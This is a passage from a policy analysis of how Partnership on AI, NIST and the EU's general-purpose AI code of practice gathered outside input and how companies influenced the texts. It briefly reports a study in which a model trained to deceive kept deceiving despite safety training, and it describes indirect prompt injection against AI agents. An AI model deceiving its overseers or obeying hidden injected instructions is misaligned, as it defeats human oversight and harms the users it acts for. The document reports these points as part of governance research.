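Some of these guidelines are specific enough to check. For example, an auditor could compare data workers' pay with the local living wage. Guideline 7 is firmer than IST's strategy on independent review, because it requires companies to give outside evaluators access before deploying the model. Guideline 13 covers staff who report problems, whom IST's list left out.

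Other guidelines leave the company a lot of room. It may omit items from the ingredient list if it judges that sharing them carries "sufficient risk of harm". It has to submit the pre-systems card to a regulator only where the law already requires that. A written safety case, which explains why the model is safe enough to develop, is only a recommended practice, and so is publishing regular reports on misuse. Guideline 5 lets the company decide which models it should not release, and PAI proposes no limit. These may be concessions to the companies in the working group or caution about practices that were new in 2023.

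### What public comment changed

Partnership on AI (2023) released the guidance in London on 24 October, a week before the British government's AI safety summit, and took comments through its website until 15 January 2024. On the day of the release, its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, emailed partners to ask them to comment on the guidance and help publicise it. David Singer of Apple forwarded her email to a public mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, under the title *Introducing Partnership on AI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023).

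PAI had expected to publish an updated version in spring 2024. Instead, it held a workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub on 11 April for 50 experts on open models. According to PAI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*, it did so because the first version had covered only the companies that train and release models, while other businesses also control part of what happens after release. A report on the workshop followed in July, and in November PAI issued three checklists, for frontier models with restricted release, frontier models in closed deployment and less advanced models with open weights.

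The checklist for open models contains the main change. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) attributes it to "extensive stakeholder feedback" in the comment period and adds three kinds of organisation:

- Model adapters train an existing model further for a particular purpose. One example is Meditron, a medical version of Meta's Llama.
- Hosting services, such as Hugging Face, make models available for others to download or run.
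- Application developers build products on top of models.

The July report, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), shows how the work of preventing nonconsensual sexual images might be divided. The original developer screens its training data. Developers and adapters add content filters, hosting services remove models designed to make such images, and application developers detect the images and let users report them. The original developer cannot do this alone, because anyone who has the weights can remove its safeguards.

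Public comment may deserve less credit for this than PAI gives it. The next steps in the October 2023 version, which predates the comments, already included a plan to "explore how responsibility should be shared" among the organisations that handle a model, according to Partnership on AI. Commenters may still have made the subject a higher priority.

The extension is also limited to open models. In the November checklist for frontier models with restricted release, Partnership on AI kept the 22 headings from October 2023, and the practices under them nearly match those on the website. The checklist defines a frontier model more strictly than the website does, since a model must meet "at least some" of the four criteria rather than any one.

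For open models, PAI stopped dividing practices into baseline and recommended. Instead, it names a primary actor and often a secondary one for each mitigation, and describes the difficulties. For example, a developer can publish a licence that bans harmful uses but may struggle to enforce it, and strict terms may push users towards less safe models. The new guidance covers more organisations but no longer identifies a minimum for any of them.

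Most of its content comes from the July report, which lists 15 mitigations and includes a table of "Initial Workshop Consensus" on who should carry out each one. Srikumar and colleagues do not explain how they established the consensus, and two pages later they list which actors suit which mitigations as an open question. They thank 28 people, by name and employer, for attending the workshop or reviewing the text. Four worked at GitHub, one of the three hosting services named as examples, and none worked at the other two, Hugging Face and Civitai.

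That matters for the wording on model hosts. They "could" moderate the models they carry, while adapters and application developers "should" add safety measures. Srikumar and colleagues also warn that checking models before upload might turn a host into a publisher. The warning may well be right, but it protects the interests of the company that co-hosted the workshop.

The third checklist, for closed deployment, makes it a minimum practice to commission independent experts for red teaming, while the website merely recommends this for closed development. It is unclear whether Partnership on AI meant to tighten the guidance, because the checklist also defines its release type as restricted access, apparently by mistake.

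On its website, PAI thanks "everyone who provided feedback" in the consultation. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, from November 2024, describes a single theme from the comments. Neither account gives the number of commenters, names them, reproduces their submissions or explains which suggestions PAI rejected, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone objected to the exceptions in the 22 guidelines. The British government, by contrast, published both a count and a reply for its draft code on AI security.

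### Use by companies, and the guidance since 2024

Neither the website nor PAI's 2025 annual report names a company that has adopted the guidance. The October 2023 press release carried eight messages of support, all from current or former members of PAI's board, steering committee or working group. None of them promised that their employer would follow the guidelines. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) called the July report "an important step forward" but did not commit the company to any of the 15 mitigations. As with IST's list, it would be hard to distinguish adoption from what developers were already doing.

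In October 2023 PAI promised to bring together a group that would apply the guidance and publish case examples every year. It did this for an earlier framework on AI-generated media, for which 18 organisations submitted case studies. But in August 2026 the list of posts on PAI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* had only six entries, none labelled as a case example, and the latest was from 26 November 2024.

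PAI has since moved on to other work, and its annual report for 2025 does not mention the guidance. The closest follow-up is PAI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*. For it, staff used working group discussions and a workshop to identify four practices for recording a model's effects after release, then reviewed where organisations were adopting them. PAI also contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as one of nearly 1,000 participants. The guidance is still online, but in July 2026 its examples of chatbots included Bard, a name Google had dropped more than two years earlier.

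### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, left PAI in October 2020 after about a year. It had joined with reservations, describing ethical principles in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* as only a first step that needed to be backed by binding safeguards.

In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in PAI. It had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also argued that members disagreed too widely for PAI's documents to be of use to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and red lines, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and it saw no prospect of PAI adopting the same position.

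PAI's general answer to concerns about company influence is its governance statement, which does not mention Access Now. The statement describes PAI as independent, with partners who contribute to its decisions but "never individually dictate" them. This addresses the fear that one company could control PAI, but Access Now had a different complaint. Even if no single member dictates decisions, a group can still have little effect on what its members do, and a text that has to suit both Meta and a rights group is unlikely to include a ban that either opposes.

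Other civil society members judged the deployment guidance more favourably. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who sat on the steering committee, called it a critical contribution to public discussion but insisted that regulation was still urgent. Wafa Ben-Hassine of Omidyar Network, also on the committee, praised the process as collaborative and diverse.

The guidance includes one of the things Access Now wanted, since guideline 18 makes human rights impact assessments a minimum practice for frontier models with restricted release. It does not list prohibited uses. Under the guidance, companies should publish terms that forbid "harmful applications", but they decide which applications are harmful.

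## NIST: an open working group, written comments and a members' consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements and technical standards. In January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation sets its policies, identifies the risks of a particular system, tests for them and acts on the results. NIST has since collected outside advice on AI risk through a working group open to anyone who signed up, written comments on drafts, and a consortium whose members sign a research agreement.

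### The public working group

On 22 June 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a public working group on generative AI (AI that produces content such as text, images, code or music). NIST asked volunteers with technical expertise from the public and private sectors to sign up through an online form by 9 July. They would work together in an online workspace and could choose to help with the group's first product, a "profile" explaining how to apply the framework to generative AI. The group had more than 2,500 members, according to JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' commentary.

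NIST's working group was far larger than the groups behind the Institute for Security and Technology's list or Partnership on AI's guidance, but its members did not control the text. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), a team of eight NIST staff and guest researchers, wrote the profile and thanked the group collectively. NIST called the group's process "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative" in the April 2024 draft of the profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), but dropped "consensus-driven" from the final version in July. The final wording is probably more accurate, since it presents the group as a source of advice to NIST.

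### From more than 400 actions to 212

The volunteers had already started when President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI assigned the profile to NIST. The agency combined the group's work with replies to a request for information, according to its page about the order, and published the draft on 29 April 2024. It took comments until 2 June and released the final version, known as AI 600-1, on 26 July.

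The profile consists mainly of numbered actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. The draft had over 400 actions, according to JD Supra and Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The final version has 212, with 58 under govern, 39 under map, 72 under measure and 43 under manage. The section that contains them shrank from 52 pages to 35. In the draft, NIST asked whether to combine or condense some actions, so it was considering a shorter list before any comments arrived.

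The totals can make the cut look deeper than it was. The first two headings, on legal requirements and on company policies, went from 14 actions to three, but only four of the 14 disappeared. Two stayed where they were, and eight have close counterparts under other headings. The four that NIST dropped would have had organisations do the following:

- define and communicate access to generative AI within the organisation
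- restrict its use where they might be unable to comply with the law
- set policies on individual and organisational accountability
- update existing policies to cover the new risks.

The only addition under these headings is a policy on evaluating a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before and after release, using internal and outside evaluators.

NIST also reworded some of the actions that survived:

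| Draft, April 2024 | Closest wording in the final version, July 2024 |
|---|---|
| "Disclose use" of generative AI to end users | "Consider disclosing" it, depending on factors such as the context and the size of the risk |
| Document the origin of training data, including copyrights and licences | Document its origin and history "while balancing the proprietary nature of training approaches" |
| Ensure that training data contains no weapons information, child sexual abuse material or graphic violence | Consider illegal and dangerous content when setting data policies, and take "reasonable measures" to review data for weapons information |
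| Restrict the use of generative AI to create child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images | Have policies and mechanisms that prevent AI systems from generating them |

The first three changes give companies more discretion. The fourth makes their task harder, because it is easier to forbid users to make such images than to build a system that won't produce them.

NIST also removed the "foundational" label, which the draft had used to mark groups of actions that organisations should treat as the minimum set. The final version calls every item a "suggested action", so companies are as free to pick and choose as they are with the list of 39 strategies. Some of the suggestions are still fairly demanding. For example, NIST recommends setting minimum performance thresholds for approving a release and having a plan to halt development of a system that poses unacceptable risk. It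 also recommends protecting whistleblowers, which the list of 39 omits, but only those who report lawbreaking, actual harm or a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety.

Both versions describe 12 risks, but NIST narrowed its definition of one, "human-AI configuration". In April, the definition included AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or behave deceptively. NIST cited an experiment in which a model that researchers had taught to deceive kept doing so despite standard safety training. The experiment did not establish whether a model would become deceptive by accident. The final definition covers only human reactions to AI, such as relying on it too much or becoming emotionally attached to it. NIST said it had left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

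The working group had the most visible influence on the choice of subjects. It concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from and how it has been altered). NIST limited the profile mainly to those four subjects and said it might add the rest of the framework later. As a result, more than 30 of the 212 actions mention provenance, while NIST tagged only four as relevant to environmental impact, one of its 12 risks. The number of actions for each risk is therefore not a reliable guide to its importance.

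### Which comments led to the changes

NIST lists 82 submissions on the draft profile. They came from AI developers such as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, trade associations, universities, digital rights groups, the attorneys general of 14 states and about a dozen individuals. Google and Anthropic are not on the list. USTelecom, a trade association for broadband companies, sent its comments on 26 June, more than three weeks after the deadline, and NIST posted them anyway.

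NIST (2024) said it would publish all relevant comments and reject any submitted with a request for confidentiality. Outsiders can therefore read what each organisation wanted, which they cannot do for the processes run by the Institute for Security and Technology and Partnership on AI. However, companies had little reason to mention embarrassing failures in comments that would be made public.

Although the submissions are published, it is hard to tell why NIST made a particular change. In the introduction to the final version, NIST says only that public comments informed the document. In one footnote, it credits "some commenters" with the point that "hallucination", the common word for an AI's false statements, attributes human traits to software, but NIST had already made that point itself in the draft.

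It is hard to tell, for example, who prompted the new clause on training data. Developers who want to protect their methods commented on the draft, and so did the associations of American record companies and music publishers, whose members want to know whose work is in the data. The clause refers to the "proprietary nature" of training, which suits the developers, but NIST's own staff may have added it. Finding out would mean searching the 82 submissions for a matching request, and even a match would not prove that NIST acted on it. The British government spared readers much of that work by publishing a question-by-question reply on its security code.

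NIST had asked whether to sort the 12 risks into technical failures, misuse and effects on society. It kept a single list in the final version and offered the three categories in a footnote as one possible arrangement. Why it decided this is unclear.

### Two drafts of the guidance on misuse

In July 2024 NIST's AI Safety Institute, set up under President Biden, published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, or AI 800-1. A dual-use foundation model is a large general-purpose model that could also help someone do serious harm, such as designing a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. The draft advised developers on how to estimate and reduce the risk of such misuse. Organisations that commented on it disagreed about how NIST should proceed.

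The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, and Data & Society, a research institute, thought the draft was too narrow. They objected that NIST had excluded bias and discrimination, even though people can misuse a model to harass a minority, and nonconsensual sexual images mostly target women and LGBTQ people. They also warned that safeguards can discriminate, since automated filters for training data often remove a disproportionate number of images of LGBTQ people. They wanted developers to consult social scientists, public health experts and the groups most likely to be targeted, starting at the planning stage.

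Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, largely accepted NIST's choice of subject but wanted it to distinguish between developers. They estimated that at least 180 published models already met the size criterion in the official definition, although few if any of them posed serious risks. They thought developers of the most capable models should write a safety case, backed by evidence, before release, and that developers of weaker models could follow lighter versions of the practices.

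Schuett and colleagues also disagreed with NIST about thresholds. Under the draft, a developer would estimate the probability and severity of harm and compare the result with a limit. They did not want that comparison to determine whether a company releases a model. They proposed that NIST also allow capability thresholds, which set the safeguards a company needs once a model can do a certain thing. A tester can check whether a model gives useful instructions for making a toxin, but nobody has good data on how often such instructions would lead to an attack.

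The software industry was more concerned about being asked to do things that nobody yet knows how to do. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) wanted NIST to acknowledge the limits of current methods for measuring misuse risk and to label practices as "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance. The criticism is reasonable, but the label would give companies an easy excuse to postpone those practices.

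The AI Safety Institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office. The institute had received feedback from more than 70 experts, according to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), which the auditing firm BABL AI published and later updated. The official notice, reproduced by FR Tracker, mentions changes in response to comments and two new appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed the added detail on timing and the expanded guidance for other companies in the supply chain.

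The supply chain addition matches requests from two quite different commenters. Schuett and colleagues had asked for more on companies that adapt other firms' models, and CDT and Data & Society had wanted developers to warn those companies that safeguards may fail after a model is adapted. The two appendices covered weapons and hacking in more detail. CDT and Data & Society had not wanted NIST to limit itself to risks of that kind.

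The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. This may be true, but advocacy groups have an incentive to advertise their influence, and several of them may have made the same recommendations.

NIST (2025) opened another round of comments until 15 March. CDT (2025) commented again, and the Institute for Security and Technology submitted material from its closed working group. Digital Policy Alert's timeline ends with the close of that consultation, and NIST appears never to have issued a final version, though it still referred to AI 800-1 in its 2026 request for comments on AI agents. The most recent version available to developers is therefore the January 2025 draft, which predates several generations of models.

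### Who wrote in about AI agents

AI agents are systems that take actions, such as running code or making purchases, with limited supervision. When NIST asked how to secure them, it received over 80 substantive comments in March 2026. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review for the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, links to submissions from about 70 organisations. About 40 are companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, JPMorgan Chase and Lockheed Martin, and at least 11 are trade associations. Most of the rest are think tanks and university researchers, and one is a US regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency.

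No union, consumer organisation or civil rights group is on their list. In 2024, by contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Public Knowledge, Queer in AI and two fair lending and housing groups all commented on the generative AI profile. The technical subject may explain part of the difference, but agents that spend people's money or read their medical records also affect consumers. An open call does little to help organisations that lack the staff to answer a long list of security questions.

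The companies agreed on many points. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than create a new one. Trade associations generally wanted voluntary guidance without detailed prescriptions. Commenters worried most about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, argued that training the model to refuse such instructions is not enough. They wanted at least one fixed control outside the model, such as a block on any payment above a set amount, regardless of the model's output.

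Some commenters doubted that existing rules fit. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that federal definitions of a security incident don't cover an agent that causes harm in a system it has permission to use. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, which current agents do not reach.

Some of the advice would also help the adviser's business. Okta, which sells software for managing digital identities, wanted every agent to have one. Several other companies promoted their own approach to the same problem. Their technical arguments may be sound, but Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST chooses could become the default that every competitor has to build around. Wallsten and Oh Lam see little danger of a single firm dominating the process for now, because the commenters sell products at many layers. They worry that courts,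 government buyers and insurers may come to treat a voluntary standard as the measure of reasonable care, which would make it hard to ignore. Only one commenter, the App Association, directly raised the risk that guidance written with giant companies in mind could shut out small developers.

### Inside the consortium

The third format, a members' consortium, is much less open. NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 and launched it early the next year with about 200 members. By December 2024 it had more than 290, including companies, universities, civil society groups and state and local governments, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. In 2026 NIST put the number at more than 280.

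NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, set out the current conditions for joining. An organisation sends NIST a letter of interest, passes a screening and normally signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a contract for joint research with a federal agency. Foreign organisations may apply, but individuals may not join on their own. The agreement must name every employee who takes part, even informally or briefly. NIST expects members to have something to contribute, such as expertise, data, products or models.

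In return, members work directly with NIST's scientists and can influence choices that public commenters can respond to only once a draft is published. At the December 2024 meeting, members presented findings on a template that companies could use to report how they apply the generative AI profile. They also discussed how to test whether models help people misuse chemistry and biology, and how to strengthen safeguards against deliberate misuse. Members of one current group will help write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST then passes to private standards bodies.

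Some consortium members also file written comments. CDT, Data & Society and GovAI all belonged to the consortium when they commented on AI 800-1, and Jonas Schuett of GovAI sat on one of its task forces. Their published comments show only part of their contact with NIST, and the same is presumably true of other members that filed comments.

Outsiders can learn little about what happens inside the consortium. NIST posted a summary of the 2024 meeting, but it lists the topics of the presentations without the findings. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, which is slightly too harsh given that summary.

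The consortium's rules on speaking in public are in one respect stricter than the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard. Under the amended consortium agreement, members may describe the consortium in public only with a set statement supplied by NIST, and may share posts about it only if NIST published them first. NIST also tells members to send it drafts of outside pieces, such as opinion articles, for its public affairs office to review and clear. In 2024 Schuett could mention the number of his task force in a public filing, but the set statement does not include such details.

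Some of this has an ordinary explanation. NIST does not want companies to use membership as an endorsement of their products, and the set statement includes a disclaimer of endorsement. But a civil society group that thinks the consortium is going wrong would also find it hard to say so and remain a member.

### A new name and a different purpose

The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. On 29 May 2026, following a recommendation in the administration's AI Action Plan, NIST took "safety" out of the consortium's name as well and called it the NIST AI Consortium. Its purpose now includes encouraging innovation and adoption and promoting the use of American AI technology. NIST invited new members, to be chosen first come, first served from organisations with relevant technical abilities, and divided the work among six task groups:

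- **Testing and evaluation:** write zero drafts of standards for checking whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
- **Annotation:** help build tools for NIST's own programme on assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- **Measurement methods:** identify gaps and open questions in the science of evaluating AI.
- **Bias effects and limitations:** work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on problems such as leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning.
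- **Documentation cards:** produce standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- **Chemical and biological security:** restart a group from the old consortium and share ways of measuring these risks.

The technical agenda changed less than the name. In 2024 the members worked on managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red teaming, and model safety and security. Evaluation is now even more prominent, and work on chemical and biological risks continues, but synthetic content and red teaming no longer have their own groups. The group on bias still has "bias" in its title, but its stated goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, and NIST's description does not mention discrimination.

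The transition also delayed activities, which NIST expected to "resume in earnest" only in August 2026, about 20 months after the first plenary meeting. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. To stay in, an organisation that had joined to work on safety had to agree to the new purpose and to the limits on what it could say about that purpose.

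## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight than the lists and guidance discussed so far. Signing it is voluntary, but it spells out duties that companies have under the EU's AI Act whether they sign or not. About 1,000 people took part in the drafting between September 2024 and July 2025, and 13 independent experts wrote the text. Those experts held closed workshops with the companies that provide AI models, which led to a dispute over how much influence the companies had.

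### Why the AI Act relies on a code

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate their "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model counts as one of the most advanced by default if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it.

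The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. EU product laws usually leave such details to technical standards, which take years to write, but these duties applied from 2 August 2025. Article 56 therefore tells the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies develop the standards. The article lets the AI Office invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, academics and other companies may support the process. If no adequate code had been ready in time, the Commission could have imposed common rules itself, which gave providers a reason to cooperate.

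Companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. Under the Act, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

In *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the code itself creates no legally binding obligations. But a company that ignores it still has to convince the regulator that its own methods are good enough.

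### Three drafts in four months

The AI Office began with a written consultation, which closed in September 2024 with about 430 responses. It also invited interested organisations and experts to join the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They worked in four groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical mitigations, and governance inside companies.

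Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led the groups and wrote the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office organised the process and selected the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests.

The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. After each draft, they met the working groups, and participants could comment in writing. The first draft drew 354 submissions and the second 336. The chairs also presented their work to representatives of the 27 member states and to members of the European Parliament. The chairs decided which comments to accept. The process did not measure how many participants supported each mitigation, unlike the 2024 expert survey on mitigations for systemic risks.

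Participants with opposite interests complained about the pace. They had from 19 December to 15 January, over the Christmas holidays, to comment on the second draft. On the day the draft came out, the technology trade association CCIA published *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), which called the process rushed and objected that the chairs were reviving ideas that legislators had rejected, such as compulsory third-party assessment. The European Writers' Council, which wanted much stricter copyright rules than the technology companies, also called the procedure rushed in a private complaint to the Commission. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that others praised the drafting as inclusive but found that its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

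The chairs did explain many of their changes, in summaries throughout the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025). For example, commenters thought 12 months was too short a time to keep records of serious incidents, so the chairs raised the period to 36. Others warned that there were too few qualified outside evaluators, so the chairs gave companies until November 2025 to find one. These explanations appear beside the measures they concern, rather than in a separate reply as with the British security code.

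However, the summaries rarely identify who asked for a change. Most refer only to "stakeholders", which could mean Google or a writers' union. Some organisations released their own submissions, but readers cannot compare the full set with the drafts.

The final round was also the least visible. Participants had until 30 March 2025 to comment on the third draft. The chairs missed the legal deadline of 2 May and published no new text until the final code came out on 10 July.

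### Who could speak to the drafters

The Commission announced separate workshops for providers, on the grounds that they are the "main addressees" of the code. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and a fourth round followed in late March. It makes sense to ask providers what is feasible, since only a developer's own staff know how long a test of an unreleased model takes, and they are unlikely to discuss it in front of 1,000 people. But a workshop before the first draft also lets companies influence the starting point, which everyone else then has to argue against.

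Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using interviews with participants and leaked lobby papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, from April 2025, a reported list of companies invited to the provider workshops included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Fifteen of the listed companies, nearly half, were American.

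As a safeguard, the European Commission promised in its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) that minutes of the provider workshops "will be shared with all plenary participants". Anonymous sources told the two campaign groups that participants never received them. The Commission may have sent the minutes later, but participants had submitted their last comments on a draft by April, so late minutes would have been of little use.

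The other participants had to submit questions in advance through the app Slido and vote on each other's. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, although sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. People could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. The Commission describes the same meetings as an opportunity to give verbal feedback and answer polls. Both accounts may be accurate, because participants could apply for a speaking slot. Sometimes they had to apply before they had seen the document under discussion.

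Voting on questions favours groups that can organise, and the Commission made organising difficult. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants, which the AI Office could have published with almost no effort, but she did not get one. Instead, she wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Industry representatives put providers, the only companies with duties under the code, at about 4% of participants. This figure is plausible. If 15 companies were nearly half of the providers invited to the workshops, a little over 30 were invited in total, or roughly 3% of 1,000 participants. They would make up about 8% of the nearly 400 organisations that the AI Office approved.

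Neither percentage is a good measure of influence, because the chairs did not hold votes. The providers also had leverage that nobody else had, because a voluntary code is useless if no major company signs it. Before the third draft, Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but the Commission did not need a charity's signature. De La Feld (2025), in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*, reports that the charity blamed "the exorbitant weight of industry".

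Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others. But by the Commission's own description, providers attended the workshops in addition to the plenary, so they had an extra channel. Whether they deserved one is open to argument. According to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19, civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own and got one only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

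A more serious allegation is that, in the months after March, leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. It appears in an opinion article, Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. If this is true, the companies could object to specific wording while everyone else had only an older draft to comment on.

### Did companies get discrimination off the required list?

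The list of systemic risks that every provider must assess is a good test of influence over the code, because its wording is short and the drafts are public. Assessing a listed risk costs a company money and may delay a release, while the company judges for itself whether an unlisted risk applies.

| Version | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks, as large-scale illegal discrimination |
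| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the list, beside a new and weaker category of "additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Off the required list; "risk to non-discrimination" becomes an example of other risks for potential consideration |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not one of the four risks that every provider must assess; an example to consider when looking for further systemic risks |

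The civil liberties organisation CDT (2024) had wanted a broader definition of discrimination in the first draft. It argued that "large-scale" could lead companies to neglect discrimination against small minorities, and that "illegal" was too narrow because nobody yet knows exactly how discrimination law applies to AI models. The chairs kept both qualifiers in the second draft. According to Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, that draft required signatories to treat large-scale, illegal discrimination as a systemic risk.

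According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft took the opposite position to CDT, sending member states confidential papers that used identical wording and asked for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft then made it optional, requiring a provider to assess it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

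This may have been a direct success for the two companies. The identical wording is good evidence that they coordinated, but it does not show that the chairs acted on their request. Papers that companies have had to publish in the German parliament's lobby register do not show whether they did. Google's short *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, on the second draft, asks for a list of risks that companies can effectively mitigate "at the model level". Neither that paper nor *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry paper in the same register, mentions discrimination.

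The chairs gave different reasons, saying that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, as the Act's definition requires. They also said that other rules, including data protection law and the Act's own rules for AI systems, were better suited to some of the risks they had removed. In the same summary, they said they had changed the label "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because of stakeholder feedback, but they did not attribute the removal of discrimination to anyone.

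CDT argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the chairs' interpretation was too narrow because the Act's introductory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of systemic risk. A joint civil society letter published by CDT (2025) added that providers must assess systemic risks even where the law also places duties on other companies.

The letter also objected that the chairs had cited existing industry safety frameworks, many of which, including Meta's and Google's, leave out bias and discrimination. The objection was reasonable, because if companies' current practice determines which risks they must assess, the code cannot correct the gaps in that practice.

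The chairs' legal argument has some force. Small, old models can discriminate against job applicants, so the risk is not obviously specific to the most advanced ones. But people can also use fairly weak models to manipulate others, and the chairs kept "harmful manipulation" on the required list. Another unsigned industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, made this argument and asked the chairs to make manipulation optional as well. They refused, and manipulation is one of the four required risks in the final code, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither the chairs' stated criterion nor the theory that companies got whatever they asked for fully explains which risks the code requires.

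Other causes coincided with the lobbying. In February 2025, between the second and third drafts, the Commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden", and the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the Paris AI summit that regulation could kill the technology. EPRS (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a shift in EU policy towards cutting red tape for businesses, which left the code in a difficult political position. Euronews (2025) reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code, but that letter became public in April, after the third draft, so it is a weaker explanation for this change.

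The chairs may have followed the companies, responded to the political mood, or reached the same conclusion from the Act's definition, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which. Some of the other 336 submissions on the second draft may have made the same request. The minutes of the January provider workshops and the chairs' notes on the submissions would help to identify the reason.

The final code gives discrimination slightly more prominence than the third draft did. Besides assessing the four required risks, a signatory must list other risks that its model could pose, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which of them are systemic. Discrimination is one of the examples it should consider. The signatory still decides whether discrimination by its model counts as systemic, but it now has to consider the question and show the AI Office the result. In IAPP's *European Commission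 receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, but that providers had also won important concessions.

### Other requests that companies made

A single example could mislead in either direction. The published company papers contain several other requests that readers can compare with the drafts and the final code:

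| Request | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
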